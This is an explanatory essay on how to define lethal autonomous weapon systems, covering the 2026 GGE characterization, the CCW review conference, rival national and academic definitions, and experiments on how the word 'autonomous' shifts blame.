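Only Türkiye spoke. Its delegate began by saying that the statement was not about paragraph 25, and talked mostly about the report's legal effect. Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the text neither creates new legal obligations nor alters existing ones. Where the report uses the word "must", Türkiye takes it to refer only to duties a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on choosing targets, and it did not want anyone to read its consent as an admission that those rules bind it as customary law.

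The delegate later addressed the characterization, calling it descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. Türkiye also read paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and denied that references to control and human judgment require constant direct control of a weapon. A drone that searches a valley for launchers could be acting within such parameters, so Türkiye can accept that it is a lethal autonomous weapon system and still hold that its army may use it.

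Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one, and that no one should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. These concerns have practical weight for a country whose industry makes the Kargu-2. The consensus on paragraph 25 settled little, since Austria also joined it but asked for the text to become the basis of a treaty.

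### When software becomes part of a weapon

Sari objects mainly to the phrase "operating together". Military doctrine usually treats a weapon system as the weapon plus whatever it directly needs to work. The drafts that referred to functional integration came close to this. Sari's example of something those drafts excluded is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The data are useful, but the battery can fire without them, so the station is not part of the weapon.

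In den Bosch told delegations that "operating together" meant the same as the old wording and avoided terms that different delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! article, because engineers have to design functional integration into a weapon, whereas things can operate together much more loosely. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, software elsewhere may classify it, and the closest weapon may attack it. An hour later, different equipment may do each job, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. Sari adds that the word "capable" could make the definition cover individual sensors and programs merely because they might contribute to an attack.

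Decision-support systems, which propose targets but do not fire, are a good test of this objection. Israel's Habsora, for instance, reportedly compares phone, image and location data to check that a flagged phone is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives a simpler example, a vision system that points out notable objects to its operator but cannot act on them.

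Suppose software of this kind finds a rocket launcher. If an analyst checks the finding and orders a missile strike on that launcher, the software stays outside the characterization, because a person determined the specific target. If the army removes the analyst and connects the software directly to a drone that cannot find targets by itself, the software identifies and selects the target and the drone engages it, so together they do everything on the list. The software would also have counted under the older wording, since the drone cannot choose a target without it. Counting it is surely right, because otherwise a state could avoid any rule by running the program that chooses targets on a separate machine from the drone that attacks them.

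The two wordings give different results when the drone has its own camera and can find launchers unaided, and the software only suggests where to look first. Because the drone can attack without the suggestions, the software was probably not part of the weapon under the June draft. It probably is under the September text, because the two operate together to find and attack a target. This partly reverses the group's decision in November 2024 to drop the clause covering systems that merely "support" the three tasks.

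Sari's reading of "capable" seems too broad, however. Grammatically, the whole combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, and its parts must be operating together. A radar that could someday feed data to a drone, but has no connection to it, is not operating together with it. His point about shifting networks is stronger, since a radar may contribute to one attack and have no part in another five minutes later.

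This matters in practice because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. If a shared sensor network counts as part of a weapon, lawyers may have to review equipment that nobody bought as a weapon, in combinations that form only during a battle. Mistakes could arise from these combinations, which is a reason to review them, but reviewing every possible one is not feasible, and paragraph 25 gives states no way to decide which ones matter.

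The text may also be too lenient about software that proposes targets for a person to approve. An analyst who approves a hundred proposals an hour has formally determined a hundred specific targets. Critics could cite the chair's requirement that people have "themselves determined" the group, since approving a machine's choice by reflex is hardly determining anything. But the text contains no test of how much thought approval needs. A program that in effect picks every target for a distracted analyst therefore falls outside the characterization, even though one that sends hints to an autonomous drone can fall inside it.

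### The British and Chinese definitions

Some governments have defined autonomy much more strictly. The British test is whether a machine can understand "higher-level intent and direction". A machine that met it would take an order like "stop the enemy crossing the river" and work out for itself what to attack, which a Harpy cannot do. In April 2018 Britain told the GGE that the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles, can detect a target using parameters its controller has set. In the British view, it cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning.

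China's 2018 definition describes a weapon with five features. It is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, and it cannot be stopped. It also kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

Both governments have since changed their positions. Britain joined the United States and others in a 2023 proposal to the GGE for draft articles on weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets "with lethal force" without further input from an operator. That wording is close to the Pentagon's definition and does not require the weapon to understand anyone's intent. China kept its five features but in 2022 narrowed their use to distinguishing "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Neither government had to renounce its old wording to welcome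 the September report, since paragraph 25 leaves later understandings open, but the talks no longer proceed from such a demanding definition.

A ban on weapons with all five Chinese features would not constrain China in practice, because few commanders would want a weapon that attacks regardless of the target. The British test fails for a different reason: it depends on whether a machine "understands", which no inspector could establish by examining it. A government could keep denying that its weapons understood anything as they became more capable.

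The best argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one would cover weapons nobody has seriously proposed to ban. The Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. It can shoot at crewed aircraft, so it appears to meet every part of paragraph 25. Several delegations wanted the cumulative "and" because they feared a broader text would restrict weapons that armies already use lawfully.

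A definition that includes the Phalanx does no harm if the rules that follow permit the weapon, for example because it defends a ship against missiles in places with few civilians. This is a good reason to prefer a broad definition, and a text that only describes weapons should not leave out the best-known examples. But the owners of such weapons then have to accept the category first and trust that the rules will be reasonable. When they accepted paragraph 25, they did not know what the rules would be or whether they would be binding.

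### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse its text and decide how the work should continue. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed negotiating a treaty, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the group of seven states pressing for a treaty wanted to move faster, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

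Governments were already far apart at the preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. Austria's delegate warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Britain wanted a mandate that preserved the consensus, and China wanted one that everybody could accept.

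The conference negotiated through the night and ended early on Saturday 21 November, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The agreement kept Schialer's two-year period but not his commitment to a treaty. The GGE will also recommend whether its draft should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist reported that the United States had argued for voluntary norms, while Russia had raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law was enough. CNA described the agreement as watered down in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

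Under the compromise, states will settle the text's legal force last. A government might accept a broad description of autonomous weapons in a voluntary code but insist on a narrow one in a treaty, so cautious delegations have reason to draft as if every phrase might bind them, most obviously "operating together" and "specific group of targets". The final decision also requires consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a binding protocol again in 2028 even if the group recommends one.

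## Automatic, automated, autonomous: where the line could fall

An automatic rifle reloads itself and keeps firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger, but the shooter still aims it, so a person selects every target. A drone that explodes only once, on a vehicle no person chose, automates target selection. The word "automatic" in a gun's name is therefore no guide to whether it is an autonomous weapon.

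Weapons that find their own targets are harder to classify. A landmine explodes and a Harpy dives into a radar, both without anyone's approval, yet most people would call the mine automatic and many would call the Harpy autonomous. Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to define the difference, but each misclassifies some weapon.

### Three words on one scale

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, sets out the usual meanings of the three terms. "Automatic" describes a device that responds in a simple, mechanical way to something in its surroundings, such as a toaster, a tripwire or a mine. "Automated" describes a machine that follows more complex rules, such as a programmable thermostat or a self-driving car. Some writers use "autonomous" only for machines that direct themselves, learn (as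 a thermostat might learn its owner's habits), or behave in ways that nobody could predict directly from their code.

Used this way, the three words refer to different ranges on a single scale of complexity, and Scharre and Horowitz found no clear boundaries between them. NATO's glossary, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, bases the distinction more on predictability. An automated system follows predetermined rules "to provide a predictable outcome", while an autonomous one pursues goals by a course that is "optimal but potentially unpredictable". A self-driving car is automated in the first usage but probably autonomous in NATO's, because it has to find its own way through unscripted traffic.

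The Pentagon's definition does not use this scale, so a device can be automatic in the engineer's sense and autonomous in the Pentagon's. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add a condition, and five are often proposed.

### Five proposed tests

Complexity is the obvious place to draw the line. A weapon would be autonomous if the rules connecting its sensor readings to its use of force were more complicated than some set level. This fits the intuition about mines and drones, but it fails to separate the Harpy, a loitering munition, from the American HARM, a homing missile that also attacks radars. As Scharre and Horowitz point out, the sensor and software of a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than those of a homing missile. The difference is how long the weapon can search, which gives the people who launch it a very different role. By their figures, a Harpy has a range of 500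 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. A HARM covers at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, which takes about four and a half minutes. A crew that fires a HARM without knowing of a specific radar will almost certainly waste it, whereas a Harpy crew only has to suspect that there are radars somewhere in the area.

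Another proposal is that a weapon is autonomous if it chooses by itself among several possible targets or courses of action. Canada's defence department used a test of this kind in 2018, when it described autonomous systems as able to "compose and select among various courses of action". But CNAS (2021) describes missiles that release smaller munitions above a group of targets, where each munition selects and engages one target in the group. These munitions choose among alternatives, yet US policy classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person has already chosen the group. A Harpy that finds only one radar in its search area has no alternatives to choose from, even though nobody chose that radar for it. A defender of the test could count "attack" and "do not attack" as alternatives, but then a landmine would also count as autonomous.

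A more promising test is how open the weapon's surroundings are. On this test, a weapon is automated if it works only in conditions its designers foresaw, and autonomous if it can work in conditions they did not foresee. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a brief on the 2017 UN talks from the Danish research institute DIIS, stresses that engineers can build weapons for the air or some underwater areas, where conditions are constrained and predictable, but that a city full of people and other machines is a far harder problem. Sari expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places.

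The landmine is again a difficulty, because its surroundings are as open as any and it is still a switch. Soldiers, farmers, children and livestock may cross its field for many years, and its designers foresaw none of them in particular. One could fairly reply that the mine ignores its surroundings rather than coping with them, but a test of how well a machine copes with the unexpected is close to a test of its complexity. Openness also depends partly on how people use a weapon, because the same drone faces a simpler task over an empty sea than over a town.

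If a weapon counts as autonomous when its user cannot predict what it will do, its classification depends on what the user is supposed to predict. The user of a landmine knows exactly what rule it follows, but cannot predict who will step on it. With some drones, the overall result is easier to predict than how the software will work. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten drones, using AI to identify targets, killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", said the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, referring to the area selected for the attack. The drones were still autonomous despite this confidence, because no person had chosen those soldiers as targets.

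Predictability can also rise with complexity, contrary to what the usual scale suggests. In *An Ethical Mine Field?*, the German researcher Frank Sauer (2024) gives the example of PARM, an anti-tank mine from the 1980s that stands on a tripod beside a road. When a tank drives over a thin fibre-optic cable, the pressure changes the amount of light passing through, and the mine fires a warhead into the tank's side. A car can cross safely, but a heavy truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might set the mine off. Sauer imagines a successor that fires only if the object also looks and sounds like a Russian T-72 tank and gives off the same heat. Its software would be much more complicated, but its user would have a much better idea of what it would hit. Sauer admits that machine learning brings errors of its own and that an enemy might fool the sensors. Even so, a test that treats unpredictability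 as the mark of autonomy could class the original mine as more autonomous than its successor.

A final candidate is learning. A weapon would be autonomous if, after activation, it could change its own rules for selecting or engaging targets without a person's involvement. France wrote in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons would most likely be able to teach themselves, and added that no such weapons existed. This definition would exclude the Harpy, which applies the same stored description of a radar signal throughout its flight but still finds a radar that nobody chose. It would also exclude many drones that use AI. Their software may have learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures, but if the engineers freeze it before launch, the drone learns nothing in the air. Conversely, a missile that learned during flight how to save fuel would be a learning machine in the ordinary sense,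 even if it could attack only the ship its crew had chosen.

Whether a weapon can learn is more useful for deciding how to regulate it than for deciding whether it is autonomous. States are supposed to review a weapon's legality before using it, and Taddeo and Blanchard cite the worry that a system which keeps learning is no longer the one the reviewers examined. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that weapons whose functioning can change after activation may be unlawful by nature, because their users cannot direct or limit the effects. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) proposed that states ensure a system could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Both texts treat weapons that learn more strictly, but neither requires a weapon to learn in order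 to count as autonomous.

### Three questions in place of one

Scharre and Horowitz have a good explanation of why these tests misfire. People use "autonomy" for at least three different things: the relationship between a machine and the person in charge of it, the complexity of the machine, and the task it performs. They propose asking about each separately:

- Does the machine wait for a person before acting, act while a person watches, or act with nobody able to step in?
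- How complex is it, from a mechanical switch to software that learns?
- Which task does it perform by itself?

How closely people supervise a machine, how complex it is, and which decisions it makes can vary independently. A mechanical thermostat is one of the simplest machines, and it runs unsupervised in an empty house. A self-driving car is very complex, but a passenger still chooses the destination. A homing missile could be given much better image recognition and use it only to hit the ship its crew had picked more reliably, which would make it more complex without letting it choose the target.

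Complexity and learning describe how sophisticated the machine is. Choice, openness and predictability also depend on where and how people use it. None of the five directly measures whether a person selected the target, which is what the standard definition is about. This makes the Harpy hard to classify, because it is simple and does not learn, yet it selects its own targets.

According to DIIS, the delegations at Geneva in 2017 were divided in a similar way. Some defined these weapons by whether a human was in or out of the loop. Britain looked at the capabilities of the whole system and required it to understand intent, while Switzerland and the Red Cross looked at particular functions. DIIS preferred the functional approach because it applies to weapons that already exist.

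Scharre and Horowitz also define autonomy by a function, the selection of specific targets. They call a weapon autonomous if it is meant to select and attack targets that no person has specifically decided to attack. This definition excludes homing munitions such as the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. The Wren ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Its sensor found the ship in a sense, but the submarine crew had already found that ship and fired at it, and the microphones corrected their aim.

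Their main reason for drawing the boundary there is less convincing. They assume that autonomous weapons, whatever they are, mostly do not exist yet, and infer that a definition covering many existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong". But a definition should help establish whether such weapons exist. By their own count, at least 30 countries had or were developing defensive systems that select and engage targets under supervision. These systems meet their definition, so they have to call the systems a notable exception. In a 2016 passage that Taddeo and Blanchard quote, the Red Cross argued instead that a definition that includes existing weapons lets governments examine what makes some of them acceptable. That seems the better approach, because only existing weapons have a record to examine.

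The three questions are useful even without that argument. The C-RAM, for example, defends bases on land by shooting down rockets and mortar rounds. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that it can count as semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it, and treats this as evidence that the US categories are imprecise. But this is a problem only if a weapon must always stay in the same category. If the category describes who selects targets in a given mode, the C-RAM can change category when its crew switches modes. This makes it harder to keep an inventory, but it accurately describes what changed.

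### Twelve official definitions and one proposal

Taddeo and Blanchard wanted a definition that did not serve any government's interests. Four features recurred most often in their twelve official texts: autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human intervention and control, and the purpose of the weapon. The texts have little else in common. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning, and the Canadian, Israeli, German and British ones give no explicit purpose, such as attacking targets. Taddeo and Blanchard also complain that none of the twelve specifies which steps of an attack the machine carries out, although the Red Cross text lists searching, detecting, identifying and tracking.

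Taddeo and Blanchard's most useful criticism concerns autonomy and control. France counted a weapon as autonomous only if it had no link at all with the chain of command. By that standard, fitting a radio to a Harpy would end its autonomy even if nobody ever used the radio. Taddeo and Blanchard instead define autonomy as the machine's ability to act without anyone intervening, and control as what people can do to supervise, limit or stop it, so a weapon can have a great deal of both. This distinction also answers governments that see no need to regulate weapons as long as a human remains in control, because a regulation would govern the kind of control people keep.

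Their own definition describes an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own "internal states" to achieve a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent directly intervening. People deploy it to use physical force against an object or a person, and it can "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention. It may also be able to change its "transition rules", but the definition doesn't require this.

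Taddeo and Blanchard use ideas from computer science to draw what they believe is a clear yes-or-no boundary. A machine is autonomous if it can change its internal state without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the machine's configuration at a particular moment. A drone might be in one state while it searches and another while it dives, and a transition rule determines when it switches. A drone that learns can rewrite this rule, but a drone that follows fixed rules also counts as autonomous if it can change state without direct intervention. A landmine is automatic because it has no goal and only reacts to whatever sets it off.

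The boundary is probably less clear than that. Sauer's PARM switches itself off after a set period, so it goes from armed to inert without human intervention or an outside trigger. Nobody would call it autonomous just because it contains a timer. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that the change has to serve the machine's own goal. But engineers had a purpose in giving the PARM its timer, just as they did in giving the Harpy its radar description, and it is hard to see what observation would show that only one of the devices has a goal of its own. Taddeo and Blanchard also accept that an autonomous weapon may do no more than fire when a sensor detects an incoming object, which is close to what a mine does.

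The "or" in the definition makes it very broad. If a crew chooses a ship and fires a homing missile at it, the missile attacks the target without intervention and could therefore qualify. The definition would cover many of the weapons navies and air forces have used since the 1940s, including those the GGE deliberately left out in September by excluding targets that people have determined.

### Six weapons

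Comparing several weapons shows how far the tests disagree. An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls its tripwire. An encapsulated torpedo mine, such as the PMK-2 that Russia and China had in service in 2015, stays underwater until a ship passes, then releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. The Phalanx gun, in its automatic mode, fires at approaching objects that match its settings while the crew watches. The Harpy searches for radars.

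The other two are harder to assess because the evidence comes from a war zone. The UN panel's 2021 account of the Kargu-2 in Libya does not establish who or what chose the targets, and the maker disputes that the drone acted alone. Tan says Russia deployed its V2U loitering munition in February 2025. The V2U's sensors and software let it keep operating where jamming cuts off radio control, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and engage targets. Ukrainian intelligence, which had reason to study the weapon but also to stress the danger, called it autonomous.

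| Weapon | Complex rules? | Choice among targets? | Open surroundings? | Particular target unpredictable? | Learning after activation? | Selects and engages without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No, a single trigger | No, it hits whoever sets it off | Yes, anyone may cross the field | Yes, though the place is known | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Somewhat, a trigger and a homing torpedo | Possibly, if several ships are near | Partly, since the sea is uncluttered but any ship may pass | Yes, though the area is known | No | Yes |
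| Phalanx, automatic mode | Yes, it evaluates threats | Yes, among approaching objects | Mostly not, it covers the air close to a ship | Partly, since the crew knows the kind of threat | No, the crew's settings apply | Yes, under supervision |
| Harpy | Few, it matches radar signals | Yes, if several radars are on | Yes, it searches a wide area for hours | Yes, the crew knows only the type | No | Yes |
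| Kargu-2 in Libya | Probably, if it recognised targets | Unknown | Yes, a moving battle on land | Only if no operator chose the target | No evidence of it | Disputed |
| V2U | Yes, reportedly AI | Reportedly | Yes, a battlefield with jamming | Yes, if it searches alone | No evidence of it | Reportedly |

None of the six weapons is publicly known to learn after activation, so a treaty limited to weapons that learn might apply to none of them. Grouping the weapons by complexity places the Phalanx beside the V2U and the Harpy closer to the landmine, although the Harpy and the V2U do much the same job. Grouping them by openness separates the Phalanx from the Harpy, but it also makes the landmine look autonomous. Choice is the only one of the five criteria that reliably excludes the landmine while including most of the other weapons.

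Many people would like a definition that counts the Harpy and the V2U as autonomous but not the landmine or the Phalanx. No single test separates them this way, but choice and openness together come close. A weapon would be autonomous if it could choose among several targets in open surroundings. The landmine would be excluded because it doesn't choose, and the Phalanx because its surroundings aren't open. Norway's 2017 exemption for tightly limited weapons worked in a similar way. The drawback is that the Phalanx might become autonomous when its ship enters a busy strait, even though the gun hasn't changed. A captain would need to know about that in advance, so the rule would have to specify how much traffic makes the Phalanx autonomous.

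### How drafters keep the landmine out

Once a soldier has armed a landmine, it explodes when the pressure on its plate is high enough, without any operator intervening. Exploding is certainly engaging a target, and responding only to enough pressure looks like selecting one. If selecting a target means only detecting something that meets a condition, as Heather Roff suspected, then a landmine fully fits the phrase "selects and engages."

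*Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and argues that every system that independently identifies and strikes targets must have one. A Harpy's profile is a kind of radar signal, while a landmine's is, roughly, anything heavy enough to set it off.

Sauer denies that a tripwire mine selects anything, because it is either on or off and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. He thinks the PARM does select targets, though crudely, because its cable lets a car pass and responds to a tank. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a tripwire also ignores anything too light to pull it. Both devices apply a threshold, and the PARM's happens to be set at a militarily useful weight. A mine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can still select targets, though very badly.

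Drafters can also avoid the result by listing exclusions. The U.S. Department of Defense directive includes mines among the items to which it "does not apply". This works well for an ordinary landmine but less well for an encapsulated torpedo mine, because the directive also expressly covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and this mine releases one. The United States has retired the only such weapon it had, so the overlap has mattered little. Scharre and Horowitz would group the torpedo mine with the Harpy, because the released torpedo can move and track a target, whereas an ordinary mine explodes where it lies.

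People usually leave ordinary mines out of the discussion because mines are very simple and therefore predictable, they cannot move, and the user often knows exactly where each one is, though not who it will hit. These are sensible grounds for treating mines separately, provided that the army keeps its maps and holds the territory. But they concern risk and control, and do not show that a mine needs a person to select its target.

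The main text of the description the GGE adopted in September lists no exclusions. A mine could fall outside the description if "identifying" a target requires more than a sensor reading that crosses a threshold, but the group never defined "identifying". The December 2025 draft mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future, which would have allowed negotiators to exclude mines by name. That would be reasonable, because mines already have their own treaties, including a protocol to the same convention.

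The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts landmines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and uses them as a warning. Militaries have mostly confined other autonomous weapons to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. They used mines with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led states first to restrict mines and then to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC's position is the most consistent because it applies the definition without exceptions. The American list openly excludes mines, which is a more familiar result. Both approaches are better than stretching the meaning of "select" to exclude mines.

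### A spectrum, and the need for a line

Horowitz, who had worked on this problem with Scharre in 2015 and presented the Pentagon's revision in 2023, now thinks the search for a boundary is a distraction. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, he and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, describe autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. They argue that it is a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it, so the useful question is "How autonomous is it?", even though everyone wants a clear yes or no.

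Inventors have been handing tasks to weapons for more than a century. Horowitz and Kahn begin with an "electric dog" that John Hays Hammond Jr. built in 1916, which followed light and was supposed to lead to self-guiding boats and torpedoes. No obvious break separates that machine from today's weapons. A 2016 Future of Life Institute article described newer systems as having more tasks, and vaguer ones. An order to hit one radar leaves a machine almost no discretion, an order to find radars in a valley leaves it some, and an order to keep the valley clear of air defences leaves it a great deal.

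A yes-or-no label also groups very different weapons together. The Phalanx and the V2U are both autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and a legislator who heard only the label might treat them alike. Horowitz and Kahn say this year's dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about wording, because the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems" did not mean the same thing. "Fully" suggests that autonomy comes in degrees, which the Pentagon's definition does not include.

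Lawyers and officials still need a line. A Pentagon manager has to know whether a project goes to senior review, and a treaty has to make clear which weapons it covers. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz themselves called such a line critical for both military planners and activists. The law often draws lines across spectrums, so the existence of a spectrum is a weak objection. A driver at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but a speed limit of 50 works because the police can measure speed. Nobody can measure discretion in the same way, and there is no unit for answering Horowitz and Kahn's question.

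Negotiators can get around this by using both a line and degrees. They can use the line to decide which weapons the rules cover, based on whether a person selected the particular target or group. Some cases are difficult, as the scattered tanks show, but most attacks are easy to classify, and courts are used to difficult cases. The rules can then depend on things that people can measure or at least describe. The December draft mentioned the types of target, the duration of the operation, its geographical scope and the number of engagements. The Red Cross would use similar limits for most autonomous weapons, and prohibit only those that are unpredictable or that target people. Under this approach, a Phalanx and a V2U could be in the same category but face very different restrictions.

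Sauer, who is more sceptical of categories, calls defining these weapons as a separate class a "non-starter", because autonomy can go into almost any weapon, whereas a nuclear warhead is a recognisable object. He wants a binding treaty to require meaningful human control whenever militaries use autonomy in weapons. Operators would have to be able to foresee the results and take back control, and others would have to be able to trace responsibility to them. This avoids the need to list forbidden machines, but a commander still needs to know when the duty begins. Sauer answers that it matters most when a machine selects and engages targets, which is very close to the definition he wanted to do without.

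## Why critics say the name is badly chosen

An engineer may accept that the Harpy selects its own targets but still object to calling it a "lethal autonomous weapon", let alone a "killer robot". Critics think these names make people imagine a machine with a will of its own, and so blame the wrong party after an attack or regulate the wrong equipment. Researchers have tested parts of this complaint, but not the most important part.

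### "Autonomous"

The word combines the Greek for "self" and "law". The case against applying it to weapons runs as follows:

1. In moral philosophy, and often in ordinary speech, people are autonomous if they govern themselves, which includes choosing their own aims.
2. No weapon does this. People decide what it should attack, where and when.
3. Calling a weapon autonomous therefore encourages people to think of it as an agent, and agents can deserve blame.
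4. The more people blame the weapon, the less they blame the commanders, operators and engineers who are responsible.

A panel of advisers to the Pentagon made a related complaint four months before the department issued its directive. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the panel wrote that the word made journalists and some military leaders picture "computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". The panel defined autonomy more modestly, as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. It added that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. Nobody is watching a drone that has lost its data link, however, so this is true of such a drone only if launching it counts as supervision. The panel also had a practical motive, since it thought the Pentagon was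 using too little autonomy, partly because of exaggerated fears.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) called the term "autonomous system" a misnomer because no machine, and no person, can perform competently in every situation. But if autonomy required competence at everything, the word would apply to nobody, so it makes more sense to call a machine autonomous only with respect to some task.

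Their more useful point is that in everyday use the word can mean either self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers managed them closely. The opposite mistake, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A drone could have complete freedom to hunt tanks in a valley and still be bad at telling a tank from a tractor. Someone who hears only that the drone is "autonomous" may wrongly assume that it can do the job well.

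The claim about ordinary speech is only partly right, because an autonomous region runs many of its own affairs while still answering to a national government, and people don't find the phrase misleading. The claim that no weapon governs itself is correct if governing oneself means choosing one's own goals, since a weapon like the Harpy does not choose whether to hunt radars.

Senators, reporters and diplomats all use "autonomous weapon", which makes it hard to hold the term to the engineers' meaning of "autonomous", a function a machine performs without a person's input. The usual defence of the name is that a technical meaning does no harm if people keep to it, but even scientists use the term differently. Chatila and Tessier note in *A Guide to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article for the French research centre CNRS, that it can refer to a machine that reacts to preset signals,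 one that works out its best route to a target it recognises, or one that searches an area for targets of a certain kind. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn found an even wider range, with some people picturing a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and others a Terminator that decides whom to kill.

Picturing the weapon as an agent can also distort legal argument. Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that they are unlawful in themselves because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), a guide by law researchers, objects that this treats the weapon as a combatant with legal duties. On the more natural reading, the duties belong to the people who plan and decide on an attack, and they must consider how the weapon is likely to behave. This reading is no easier on the military, because a commander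 who sends a drone that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town has still broken the law and cannot blame the drone.

The negotiators in Geneva took the same view in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS. Under that draft, humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The weapon's name should therefore not change who is legally responsible, though it could still change whom the public blames.

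### Whether the word changes whom people blame

The closest test is in *Hazardous machinery*, by the psychologists Dawtry and Callan (2023). They had 145 people each read eight short accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals, four about an "autonomous robot" and four about a "machine". The descriptions were otherwise identical. In one, the device was moving a metal rod, which pierced the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt.

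On a seven-point scale, the label "autonomous robot" raised people's ratings of the device's agency, meaning capacities such as self-control, by 0.27 points and their blame of the device by 0.29. When Dawtry and Callan repeated the experiment with 143 other people, the increases were 0.30 and 0.35. The label did not make people credit the device with feelings.

This supports the idea that the name makes people see an agent and blame it, although the effect is small. The results do not support the further idea that people then blame humans less. In the first experiment, participants blamed a manager who was directly responsible for safety almost equally under both labels. The difference was 0.03 points toward more blame (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), so any reduction was probably tiny.

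In a third experiment, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot, described to some as having advanced abilities and to others as more basic. All then read about a raid on a compound in which the robot fired its machine gun in unclear circumstances and a girl later died of her wounds. Participants blamed the robot more when it was advanced, with an average score of 3.53 compared with 2.95 for the basic version. Blame for the commanding officer hardly changed, at 5.02 and 5.03. They blamed the operator slightly less when the robot was advanced, at 4.73 compared with 4.90. This difference could easily be chance, but with about 140 people in each group, the true reduction could be as large as half a point.

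None of these experiments compared an "autonomous weapon" with an otherwise identical "automated weapon", which is the comparison that matters most here. The first two changed "machine" to "autonomous robot", so the word "robot" may explain the whole effect. The third changed what the robot could do but not its name. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study of 164 people at North Carolina State University that comes a little closer. Participants tended to blame robots for workplace accidents only if they believed the robots were autonomous, which suggests that autonomy matters separately from being a robot.

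There is also some evidence that people do shift blame between humans and machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In one of their studies, blaming one agent more went with blaming the other less, whether the agent was a person or a machine. Perhaps Dawtry and Callan found no such shift because they told participants outright that the manager was responsible for safety. After a real drone strike, the public may not know who set the search area or approved the software, so blame may shift more easily. This is a guess that an experiment could easily test.

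### "Lethal"

Whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it as well as on its design. A Harpy attacks radars, but it may also kill a radar's crew. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, by the military technology researcher Austin Wyatt, reports Ajey Lele's argument that no definition based on lethality can be foolproof, because the same system may be lethal on one deployment and not on another. Wyatt adds that an uncrewed vehicle built to carry supplies could also cause deaths, though a ban on "lethal" systems might not cover it.

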